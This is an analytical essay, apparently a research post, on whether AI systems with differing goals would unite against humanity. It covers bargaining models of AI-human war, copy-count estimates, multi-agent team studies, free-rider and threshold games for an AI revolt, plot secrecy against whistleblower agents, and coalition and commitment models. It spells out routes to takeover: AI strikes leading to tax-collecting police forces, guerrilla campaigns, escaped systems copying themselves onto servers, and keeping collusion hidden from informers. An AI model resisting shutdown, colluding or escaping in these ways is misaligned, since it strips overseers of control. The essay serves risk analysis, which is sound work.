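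The same commenter considered an alliance of humans with all the AI systems but one. After defeating that one, the allies might turn on another member. AI systems would meanwhile be gaining power relative to humans, who would eventually be more of a burden than a help. This is a reason to doubt that an alliance between humans and some AI systems would last. But any AI member could also be the next target, so Hanson's fear of repeated seizures applies to AI systems too, at least while none of them is sure of being among the final winners.

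Someone in the discussion, apparently Hanson, accepted that AI systems could become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. This was a reply to a commenter who had compared humans to horses, which coordinate badly and lost control of their future. But horses did not build humans, and humans did not start out working for particular horses. AI systems start with ties to particular makers and users, and those ties could conflict with any loyalty to other AI systems.

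The commenter answered with an imaginary history of Atlantis, an agrarian island that Europeans discover in 1500. The islanders' religion forbids them to learn European languages or ideas, though they may use European tools. They buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen, and by 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. The commenter thought the islanders would have lost power long before then, even though every European had arrived on the islanders' terms. The story is a persuasive warning against depending on others for all technical knowledge. But it also makes the Europeans an obvious group from the start, because the religious ban allows all of them, and none of the islanders, to understand the technology.

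Human law could do the same for AI systems. If it treats them all as property, they share a grievance even if their goals differ. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein writes that perhaps the most likely scenario is that states incorporate AI systems but enslave them, which would give the systems a powerful incentive to rebel. He compares AI systems and humans in such a state to two ethnic groups in one country. Hanson, in his Quillette essay, also warns against enslaving AI systems that might resent it. He thinks freeing them would cost little, since AI workers would be so easy to copy that their wages would stay near subsistence.

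Guive Assadi would go further and give AI systems property rights. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that AI systems with property would have a stake in the existing legal order and more to lose by rebelling. Everyone who benefits from secure property has reason to fear that once seizures become normal, they may be next. In a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says this should make AI systems more reluctant to steal all human property or kill everyone. Property rights would also give some AI systems a reason to side with humans against other AI systems.

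Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that respect for property would extend to humans. A farmer's neighbours don't consider him a thief for taking a hen's eggs, and AI systems could similarly respect one another's property while taking everything humans own. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, which humans could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and predict that the humans there would soon hold nearly all the real power. Both comparisons assume that the weaker party can do almost nothing for itself, so they are much less convincing for a period in which humans still hold a large share of power and an AI system that robbed them would be starting a fight damaging to itself.

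Shutdown is perhaps the best candidate for a common cause, since an AI system can rarely achieve its goals once someone has switched it off or changed them. Goldstein expects off-switches and the right to self-improve to be among the hardest disputes to settle. Accepting an off-switch makes an AI system weaker, and gaining even a limited right to improve itself makes it somewhat stronger. Both therefore affect the next round of bargaining in a way that ordinary compromises over money do not.

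But an AI system that wants to survive may not want other AI systems to survive. It may be pleased when humans shut down a competitor, especially if it gets the competitor's computers. The agents have a common interest when humans threaten all of them together, for example with a law that makes every advanced system accept modification. Human control could also split AI systems into two camps if only some companies built their systems to accept it. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that an AI system that lets humans shut it down or change it could not merge with one that does not.

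### How much organisation a war requires

Goldstein argues that AI systems could fight humanity without a government of their own if they could make decisions together well enough to gather the power to compete with human states. He says digital technology offers several ways to do this. AI systems could vote in online polls, pool money in cryptocurrency without a human government's help, and use cyberattacks to punish members who broke the rules.

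Goldstein thinks a government could grow out of much smaller projects. AI workers might begin with a strike at one company. They might then pool resources for something that benefits many of them, such as research on AI capabilities, and adopt rules for turning their separate preferences into joint decisions. Next, AI systems might pay for a police force to defend them from hostile humans and AI agents. If the force grew until it could resist a small state, it could also collect taxes by threatening those who refused. Another route could be a very large AI-run corporation that protected AI interests and controlled enough resources to rival a state.

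Each step requires more of the participants than the one before. A few systems with the same employer can strike, but taxation requires an authority that can make unwilling systems pay. Goldstein does not show that the early steps would lead to the later ones, and human workers have often gone on strike without founding a state. His sequence is more useful for recognising growing organisation among AI systems than for predicting it. Growth in these steps would also leave humans time to respond while the organisation is still small.

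AI systems could fight without a government, however. Most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most war casualties, and Goldstein suggests that AI systems within a human state might wage a guerrilla campaign. They might not be well coordinated, but they could act together enough to disrupt the human government. States with weak political institutions would be especially vulnerable. If the rebels won in one of these states, they might found an AI state, which could later fight other countries.

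Goldstein deliberately leaves open whether the AI systems in such a war would be one agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union, corporation or government of different ones. He wants an analysis that covers all of these, and he thinks the structure of the agents matters less than "the structures of the game they are playing". His definitions also help him avoid the issue. He considers only AI systems with human-level power, strategic reasoning and goals that conflict with humanity's, but he doesn't specify whether their goals conflict with one another's.

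Goldstein analyzes conflict between AI systems and humans with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why wars happen despite their costs. Suppose the two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 0.4. But if the AI systems put their chance of winning at 80 percent and the humans put their own at 70 percent, they expect 0.64 and 0.56 from fighting. These add up to 1.2, more than the whole pot, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. He also expects commitment problems, since humans cannot trust AI systems to keep today's bargain once the AI systems have grown stronger.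 A war might also be hard to limit, because AI systems may have no cities or civilians for both sides to agree to spare.

The model has only two players, so it assumes that "the AIs" can accept an offer as a single party. This assumption matters more for making peace than for making war, because a loose collection of rebels can disrupt a country but may have no one who can accept a settlement for all of them or stop members who dislike it. Humans might also make peace with some AI systems and not others, which a model with one AI player cannot represent. Goldstein's conclusion that war is a serious risk may well hold despite these complications, but how united the AI systems are would affect how likely war is and how it could end.

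### When to add up the power of several systems

None of these writers gives a rule for when several AI systems count as one side, but their arguments can be combined into such a rule. It makes sense to add up the power of a set of AI agents in a particular conflict if they want the same result, can act together to get it, and have no better offer from the other side.

The shared aim can be narrow. Agents that disagree about everything else may all want humans to give up the ability to switch them off, and they could be one side in that dispute but rivals in the next. Instances that are one agent by Carlsmith's test almost automatically share an aim. For separate agents, similar training or a common legal grievance is some evidence of a shared aim, but being AI systems is not enough.

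How much coordination the agents need depends on their goal. Goldstein's guerrillas need very little, whereas a group that means to govern territory or keep a peace agreement needs a way to make and enforce joint decisions. Agents that could together shut down a country's electricity might be unable to run the country afterwards. Anyone estimating the agents' combined power should therefore specify what the agents would use it for.

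The condition about offers comes mainly from *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, in which Carlsmith compares an agent's favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best it can do without taking over. Humans can improve that alternative by offering wages, property or a promise not to modify the agent. They can more easily make it better than a takeover when many partners would have to share the takeover's gains. But the agent has to believe the offer, and humans would need to trust the agent to keep its side of the deal as it becomes more powerful.

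In the example with 40 units of human power and five agents of 12 units each, the humans must cut off communications with two agents to outweigh the rest. They need to win over only one, because its 12 units move from the agents' side to theirs. An agent that only agrees to stay neutral helps the humans no more than one they have cut off.

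## How the abilities of many AI systems add up

In the invented world of five AI agents with 12 units of power each, the agents' total of 60 is the sum of their individual power. Real abilities may not combine this way, even among agents on the same side. If working together wasted a third of their effort, their combined power would be 40 units, only enough to match the humans. It might be well over 60 if dividing the work let each agent achieve more than it could alone.

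### Speed, quality and numbers

*Superintelligence 5*, a post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, its overall performance "across many very general domains" must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system. It can improve by gaining members or organising them better.

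AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* describes corporations as closer to collective superintelligence than to the other two forms of superintelligence, but notes that Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than current human groups. A thousand AI agents that build software together might therefore show collective intelligence and still be far from collective superintelligence.

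According to *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), a group is collectively intelligent only if its parts have some agency or intelligence of their own, or can at least react to their surroundings and to one another, and if this is central to how the whole becomes intelligent. A thousand copies of a model that each answer a different customer's emails do not meet this test, but they would start to meet it if they divided up one job, shared their findings and combined the pieces into a single result. How well the members of a group coordinate may matter more than how intelligent they are. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 experiment in which human groups solved puzzles, negotiated and played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and their performance depended more on the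 members' ability to coordinate than on their average or highest intelligence.

A collective can use its numbers only on work that it can split up, a limit that a single fast mind doesn't have. The notes in *Superintelligence 5* give the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one. A group may have more varied knowledge than an individual, although a single fast system could also try varied approaches one after another.

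Bostrom thought that a loosely integrated collective might be unable to solve some problems that have many interdependent parts and no steps that can be checked separately, unless it first made itself more intelligent. He suggested that some kinds of strategic thinking might be among these problems, which is relevant to takeover because overpowering humanity would require a good deal of strategy. He also imagined an organisation of very well coordinated workers who could run most businesses and invent most technologies, but who neglected a few essential precautions and caused their own collapse.

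Bostrom described a "copy clan", a set of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would not lose effort to conflicting aims as human organisations do. By Carlsmith's test, such a clan counts as one agent if its goal is impartial. But even copies that agree about everything have to tell one another what they have learned, unless they can share memories directly, which Bostrom thought possible for some forms of AI.

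### From training to a head count

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. If they had roughly human abilities and coordinated, they could win by having more workers and resources. He estimates their numbers by comparing the computation needed to train a model with the computation needed to run it. Training a large model takes so much more computation than running one copy that a developer that switches its computers from training to running can suddenly run a great many copies.

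Karnofsky takes his framework from a report by Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI would require. He assumes that an AI system able to do any job a person can do remotely will arrive around 2036, that training it will take 10³⁰ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and that running one copy will take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 317 million years, or 317 million copies for one year.

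That many copies would be more than 1,000 times the number of people at Intel or Google and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. They would also equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion. Four doublings would take the copies past that total. He expects them to multiply quickly, because they could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same computers.

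The result changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below alters one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Assumption | Original value | Altered value | Result for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used for training | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.2 million copies |
| Computation needed to run one copy | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 32 million copies |
| Share of the training computation available for running copies | All of it | One tenth | 32 million copies |
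| Ability of each copy | Equal to one human worker | Ten copies needed to match one worker | The work of 32 million people |
| Working hours of each copy | The same as a person's | 168 hours a week against a person's 40 | The work of 1.3 billion people |

The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training took. The developer's computers could run about 160 million copies if training took them two years, or almost 1.3 billion if it took three months.

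Karnofsky set the running cost at about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, which raises the number of copies. He also chose a fairly low figure for training, which lowers it, and he says that the report's central assumptions would together have given more copies. Oddly, a cheaper way to train the same model would reduce the number of copies in this calculation, because the developer would need fewer computers, while a cheaper way to run the model would increase it.

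Even the smallest result in the table, 3.2 million copies, would be more than ten times the workforce of Intel or Google. The claim that AI systems could outnumber the human experts in a given field is therefore much safer than the claim that they could soon rival humanity as a whole. If two tenfold errors had inflated the estimate, the first claim would still hold for many fields, but the second would not hold until the number of copies had doubled about eleven times.

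For comparison, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at one time on its most-used internal platform. Karnofsky's figure of 317 million AI copies is about 10,000 times larger. Each copy could do any job a person can do remotely, so the gap in working capacity may be even bigger. However, the Anthropic figure covers only one platform at one company.

Karnofsky replies to people who expect rival AI systems to keep one another in check that what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". Even if the systems coordinate against humans, as he assumes, their number could overstate their combined abilities, because large numbers of workers may get in one another's way.

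The history of human science may suggest that adding researchers does little to speed up discovery. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances between 1800 and 2000 from four published lists. The number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the commenter guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, so the total hardly changed. The commenter blamed poor organisation, since researchers can read only so many papers. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who worked on the material graphene, said each new experiment was much harder than the last, and doubted that science could keep up its current progress if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. If the second explanation is right, a huge population of AI researchers could still achieve far more than a small one, although each member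 would add less and less.

### Teams against single agents

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents work together. Teams usually use more computing power than single agents, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made such comparisons across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

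The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigned and reviewed the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debated as equals. A hybrid team had a lead agent, but its members could also talk to one another.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
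|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 81% better | Independent, 57% better |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, 9% better | Independent, 35% worse |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, 6% better | Independent, 11% worse |
| Computer administration and similar command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 2% better | Centralised, 19% worse |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 2% worse | Independent, 15% worse |
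| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 39% worse | Independent, 70% worse |

The percentages for teams are relative to the single agent's performance. On financial analysis, for example, centralised teams succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, against 34.9 percent for single agents. Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but results varied very widely across those tasks and structures.

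Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of a task, presumably because there was less left to gain. This threshold is only a rough guide, since decentralised teams still did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues treat the statistical interaction behind the threshold as showing a direction rather than a confirmed effect, because the study covers only six sets of tasks and two of those had just 20 problems each.

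Other comparisons have been less favourable to teams. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with five team structures on questions that require several facts in succession, and limited how much text the models could generate while thinking. With a limit of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), single agents answered 41.8 percent correctly on average, and the best team structure, a debate between two agents, answered 38.8 percent. At 10,000 tokens the difference almost disappeared. Teams did better at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither arrangement could reason usefully in so little text.

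Automatic methods for designing teams also performed poorly. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six systems that choose the agents' roles and organise their work. The teams mostly did worse than a much simpler method, which asks one model the same question five times and takes the most common answer, even though some teams cost up to ten times as much. Jwalapuram and colleagues also found that many of the roles in the teams duplicated one another.

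Jwalapuram and colleagues count the five-answer method as a single agent, but it could equally be described as five copies that vote without communicating. Described that way, the study is evidence against elaborate organisation but not against using several copies. The independent teams in Kim and colleagues' study also worked without communicating, and they did worst on five of the six tasks. Those teams had no vote to remove mistakes, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

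A good design can still help. Jwalapuram and colleagues created 588 financial puzzles in which the solver had to find several investors' trades in a long table of share prices and work out when each investor reached a given profit. They then designed a team by hand, with some agents extracting the data, others doing the calculations and ordinary computer code coordinating them. This team generally did better than both the automatic designs and the five-answer method, except when its agents ran on GPT-4o, a weaker model. But a modest gain in quality, in Bostrom's sense, improved results more than a good deal of organisation did. One copy of the newer GPT-5, using the five-answer method, reliably beat the most sophisticated teams of GPT-4o agents while generating less than half as much text.

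### Why some work gains from a team

Financial analysis divides easily into parts. In Kim and colleagues' example, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effects on a company's operations. A lead agent then combined their reports. A single agent had to do its research one step at a time, and its results were shallow and too narrow.

The Minecraft tasks had no such parts. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe took only a moment to find and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The team used its budget on messages about a three-step job.

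Sequential work and communication both limit how much a large group can speed up a project. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, including 10 days of work that has to be done in order. Ten agents could share the other 90 days' work and finish in 19 days. A hundred could finish in just under 11, but no number of agents could finish in fewer than 10. Suppose also that each agent adds a tenth of a day of communication to the project. Thirty agents would then finish in 16 days, a hundred in about 21 and a thousand in about 110, which is longer than one agent would take alone.

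Communication may grow faster than the team. If every agent talks to every other, a team of four has 6 pairs and a team of nine has 36. Kim and colleagues estimated that the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) rises with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a large team would more than triple the turns. Single agents took about 7 turns per task and hybrid teams about 44. With a fixed budget, each member of a team larger than three or four had little left for its own reasoning.

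Messages can also lose information. Tran and Kiela express this mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team writes using only C. Then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), which means that the messages contain no more information about the answer than C does. An agent that sees all of C could write the same messages itself and answer from them, so at its best it must do at least as well as the team.

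The proof assumes that the single agent uses its information perfectly, which real models do not do. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing part of the text with random words. The single agent did better when they replaced 30 percent of the text, but a team that worked through the problem in steps did clearly better at 70 percent. The proof also assumes that all the information starts in one place. If a thousand agents are each monitoring a different computer network, no single agent has all the information, and messages between them can only add to what each one has.

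Teams and single agents also make different mistakes. In one set of 1,175 questions, Tran and Kiela found that the single agent was right 389 times and the team 337 times. The team considered about twice as many possible answers but often drifted from the question. Choosing the right answer whenever either system had found it would have given 461 correct answers. A group that could reliably recognise good answers could therefore gain a lot from its members' differences, although running both systems would take more computing power than running one.

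### How teams fail

Many failures of AI teams come from how the team works rather than from any one member's lack of ability. The best-known classification, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), identifies fourteen kinds of failure. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an early version of their study covered 150 tasks and sorted the failures into three groups: badly specified roles or tasks, members working at cross purposes, and failure to check the result properly before the team stopped. Cemri and colleagues call the second group "inter-agent misalignment", which here means poor coordination and does not imply that the agents had goals opposed to those of their developers.

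*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a later version with more than 1,600 records of teams at work. Cemri and colleagues concluded from these that better models would not remove all the failures, because even "organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if they are badly structured. Clearer roles and better management were not enough in the early tests either. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that AI teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, and can do so more frequently.

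Agents can reduce mistakes somewhat by checking one another's work. In Kim and colleagues' study, agents working alone left out information they needed in 16 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for centralised teams. Hybrid teams had the most complicated rules, and coordination failures affected 12 percent of their work, compared with 2 percent for centralised teams. An AI coalition would face the same choice between leaving mistakes uncorrected and spending effort on supervision.

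These failures may become less common. Today's agents mostly communicate by writing text, which is slow and leaves things out. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might one day exchange their internal states directly, which could change how the benefits and drawbacks grow with team size. Their study used models from 2025 or earlier, and the same limits may not apply to much stronger ones. More capable agents might organise themselves better, but they would also have less need for a team on tasks that one of them could do alone.

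### What a head count can measure

The number of agents in a group is a reasonable measure of how much routine work it can do, especially when the work consists of many separate jobs, but a poor measure of how well it can plan. Ten thousand agents can search computer systems for security holes with hardly any communication, and will probably search close to ten thousand times as many systems as one agent could in the same time. They might be little better than one agent at deciding what to do with the holes they find.

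The team experiments hold the budget fixed, so every new member leaves less for the others. In Karnofsky's scenario, each copy brings its own computing power, so the experiments do not refute his argument. Giving all of that power to one agent so that it can think for longer would probably add little. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, raising the limit on thinking from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens improved the single agent's average score by less than one percentage point. Running more agents may often be the best available use of extra computers, even if a team wastes much of the computing power it receives.

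But the experiments are evidence against treating 317 million copies as 317 million times as powerful as one. The largest teams that Kim and colleagues tested had nine members, and with one of the two models used in this test, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. Mixing models of different strengths improved decentralised teams by only about two percentage points, and mixed centralised teams did worse than those made up only of the stronger model. These results come from a single web-research task, so they are weak evidence about thousands of agents, which would presumably split into smaller groups as people in large organisations do.

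A small number of running AI systems is not very reassuring, because it could rise quickly. Karnofsky considers a world in which people deliberately run only a few human-level AI systems and leave most computers for other uses. One escaped system could then rent or break into servers, copy itself and earn money to rent more. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The danger depends on how many computers an escaped system could reach and how soon anyone would notice, and little on how many systems are already running.

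## Models of whether AI systems with different goals would unite

Even if AI agents together had enough power to defeat humans, each might prefer to let the others take the risk. The economist Mancur Olson described the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a trade union wins higher wages for a whole industry, workers who never joined get the rise too. Each worker would prefer that others pay the dues, and in a large industry one person's dues make almost no difference to the result. Olson concluded that large groups often fail to pursue interests that all their members share. They succeed mainly when they can compel people to contribute or offer "selective incentives", benefits that go only to contributors.

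AI agents that want to be free of human control could face the same problem. If a revolt ended humans' ability to switch AI systems off, every AI system would benefit, including those that had not taken part. If it failed, humans would presumably delete the rebels and keep the rest.

### When joining pays

A free-rider game can model whether AI agents would unite in a revolt. Suppose there are five agents, and success would be worth 20 to each. Every agent that joins raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points but risks deletion, which counts as a loss of 5. Joining improves an agent's own prospects by a tenth of 20, which is 2, so it loses 3 overall whatever the others do, and nobody joins. Yet if all five joined, the revolt would have a 50 percent chance of success, and each agent would gain 10 and lose 5, leaving it better off than if nobody had joined.

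Now suppose that a revolt succeeds if and only if at least four agents join, and that only the participants share the gains. Joining still lowers an agent's payoff by 5. An agent that expects to revolt alone should stay out, but one that expects three others to join can gain 20. This is a threshold game (the stag hunt is the best-known example) with two stable outcomes: all five agents revolt, or none does. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the everyday example of a seminar that people attend only if enough others do. Once a few people stop coming, the rest find it less worthwhile, and the seminar can end even though everybody wanted it to continue.

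Small changes in what the agents expect of one another can decide the outcome of a threshold game. In the example, an agent should join if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that at least three of the other four will. If it believes that each will join with probability 50 percent, independently of the rest, that chance is 31 percent and it joins. If it believes the probability is 40 percent, the chance is 18 percent and it stays out. So a population of AI agents could be peaceful for years and then revolt without any change in its members' goals, perhaps because one visible success made each more confident that the others would join.

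The game that best models AI agents' choice to join a revolt depends largely on whether the winners can withhold the gains from agents that stayed out. They can withhold computers, money and territory, but they can't easily withhold freedom from shutdown if nobody is left to shut agents down. A revolt over shutdown alone would therefore suffer more from free riders than a revolt over resources. Humans can also offer their own selective incentives by rewarding agents that stay loyal, although such a reward is worth little to an agent that expects the revolt to succeed.

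### The chance that a plot stays secret

Barnett objects to takeover stories on the grounds that any AI system a plotter approaches might expose the plot. If each of n invited agents independently reports the plan with probability p, the plan stays secret with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 percent, that probability is 82 percent with 10 agents but only 36 percent with 50. If the agents all decide alike, so that either every one of them reports or none does, it is 98 percent regardless of how many are invited.

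| Chance that an agent reports | Still secret among 10 agents | Still secret among 50 agents | Still secret if all decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 99% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 98% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 90% |

The chance that a plan stays secret depends on the number of independent decisions about whether to report it, which may be far smaller than the number of agents. If the 50 agents are ten copies each of five models, copies always decide alike, and each model has a 2 percent chance of reporting the plan, it stays secret 90 percent of the time. Barnett expects more variety than this, because companies train models separately and then adapt them to different jobs, whereas people who expect AI systems to unite tend to picture copies of a few models. Researchers could measure, at least roughly, how independently AI systems decide by giving many instances of different models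 the same chance to inform on one another.

Humans can also try to raise the chance of a report. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes several kinds of whistleblower agent. Some would work alongside the agents they watch and collect a bounty for flagging suspicious behaviour, such as companies' bidding agents taking turns to win. Others would only observe messages and shared memory, and a third kind would disturb the environment to see whether the suspected coordination persists. Even an unreliable whistleblower makes collusion riskier. In the table, a plot among 50 independent agents would nearly always be exposed if each agent's chance of reporting it rose from 2 to 10 percent.

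A bounty may also produce false reports, and humans who have investigated many of them may ignore a true one. If they act on only half of the reports, a 2 percent chance of a report protects them only as much as a 1 percent chance would if they acted on every report. The plotters can also approach the agents least likely to object first. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, the blogger Thane Ruthenis asks how humans could be sure that the first hidden message an informer decodes isn't a convincing argument for turning against them. Such an argument would have to work on every informer, which is much harder if the informers are different models.

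### Coalitions that would not fall apart

A group of AI agents could overcome all of these obstacles and still fail to unite, because each member might fear becoming the next target after they won. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modeled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). They designed their model for politicians who can kill or exile one another and have no constitution to restrain them.

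Each actor in the model has a fixed amount of power. A group can take over a larger group that contains it if it holds more than half of the larger group's power, though the paper also allows for a higher threshold. Actors who lose are eliminated, and those who remain want as large a share of the final coalition's power as possible, so they prefer weak partners to strong ones. Nobody can make a binding promise, so an actor who helps to expel a rival has no protection against its partners afterwards.

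A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it could expel the rest and then be self-enforcing itself. Because the definition refers to itself, one applies it to the smallest groups first. A single actor is self-enforcing because it has no one to expel. A pair with unequal power is not, because the stronger member has more than half of the power and can expel the weaker. A group of three is self-enforcing if no two members have equal power and none holds more than half of the total. Any two members could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part.

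Suppose humans have 6 units of power and three AI agents have 3, 4 and 5. The total is 18, so a coalition needs more than 9 to win.

| Coalition | Power | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and the 4-unit agent | 10 | No, humans hold 6 of the 10 units |
| Humans and the 5-unit agent | 11 | No, humans hold 6 of the 11 units |
| The three AI agents | 12 | Yes |
| Humans with the 3-unit and 4-unit agents | 13 | Yes |
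| Humans with the 3-unit and 5-unit agents | 14 | Yes |
| Humans with the 4-unit and 5-unit agents | 15 | Yes |
| All four | 18 | No, the three AI agents could expel humans and hold together |

These are all the coalitions strong enough to win. Of the self-enforcing ones, the coalition of the three AI agents has the least total power, and each agent prefers it to any self-enforcing coalition with humans because it gets a larger share. The 3-unit agent gets 3/12 of the power, or 25 percent, instead of at most 23 percent. The 4-unit agent gets 33 percent instead of 31, and the 5-unit agent gets 42 percent instead of 36. The agents therefore exclude humans, even though they feel no loyalty to one another.

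If the strongest agent's power rises from 5 to 8, the total rises to 21, and a coalition needs more than 10.5 to win. The three AI agents have 15 units together, but the strongest holds more than half of those, so it could expel the other two once humans were gone. The other two can foresee this. Humans and the two weaker agents together have 13 units, enough to win, and no member holds more than half of those. The other self-enforcing coalitions are larger, with 17 and 18 units, so the two weaker AI agents side with humans against the strongest.

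The actors' goals were the same in both examples. In each case, the stable coalition with the least combined power formed against the strongest actor, which was humanity in the first example and an AI agent in the second. Humanity's position also depends on its own power in a surprising way. With the AI agents fixed at 3, 4 and 5 units, varying only human power gives the following results, excluding exact ties.

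| Human power | Winning coalition | Are humans in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | The three AI agents | No |
| Between 1 and 5 | Humans with the 3-unit and 4-unit agents | Yes |
| Between 5 and 12 | The three AI agents | No |
| More than 12 | Humans alone | Yes |

Humans with 4.5 units would be safer in this world than humans with 6. Acemoglu and colleagues found something similar in a follow-up paper about military juntas, whose members may try to reduce their own power to be part of the final ruling coalition. Very weak humans would lose their place in the alliance because they could no longer help the 3-unit agent balance the 4-unit agent, so it would be rash to treat this result as advice to disarm. If the AI agents' power tripled while human power stayed at 6, humans would be useful partners, but if it tripled again they would be too weak to matter. An alliance that depends on humans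 having a middling amount of power might not last long while AI systems are improving quickly.

The model's actors care only about their share of power, so it leaves out AI agents that would like humans to survive and agents whose goals are close to another agent's. It also assumes that all actors know each other's strength, fighting uses up no resources, defeated agents never return from hidden copies, and humans count as one actor. The players also look far ahead. The follow-up paper found that shortsighted players behave more as the economist Gordon Tullock had expected, with one member of a junta tending to end up in sole charge. In the first example, a shortsighted 4-unit agent might join the 5-unit agent in expelling the weakest and then be expelled itself.

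Perhaps the model's most important omission for AI systems is binding promises. The 8-unit agent would be a good partner for the other two if it could prove it would never expel them.

### Promises that AI agents might be able to make

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AI systems to have ways of making promises to one another that humans could not use. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he considered a world of twenty superintelligences with different goals. He thought the natural outcome was for them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because humans cannot reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence. Elsewhere he has said that if twenty entities much smarter than humans could all do better by cooperating, it takes some hubris to suppose they won't.

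*Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, models a simple version of agents that read each other's code. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators might get 3 each and two betrayers 1 each, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Normally each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does. But a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise betrays. If both players do this, they get 3 each. If either switched to a different program, the other's program would betray it, and it would get at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so cooperation is an equilibrium without courts, trust or repeated play.

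The simple program fails if the two texts differ by a single character, and later researchers have designed more flexible programs that cooperate if they can prove the other program will. Even so, the result shows only that cooperation is possible, because two programs that always betray are also in equilibrium. Agents would also have to agree on which bargain their programs should enforce. Modern AI systems are harder to read than short programs, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. An agent would also need to know that the code it inspected was the code running.

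*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* suggests that AI systems whose minds are hard to read might redesign themselves so that other AI systems could see they were trustworthy. This would take a lot of work, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the benefits could be enormous, because many more deals become possible when each side knows the other will keep its word. They also imagine AI systems building a joint successor to make a deal hold. They think humans could not safely take part in building one, because humans could neither design a trustworthy mind themselves nor tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

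Ruthenis describes the successor as an agent whose makers give it all their resources and whose values are a weighted sum of theirs. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, had argued earlier that such merging could let AI systems coordinate using far fewer resources than humans do. A merged agent would have no internal conflicts of interest, so it would not need to use resources to manage them.

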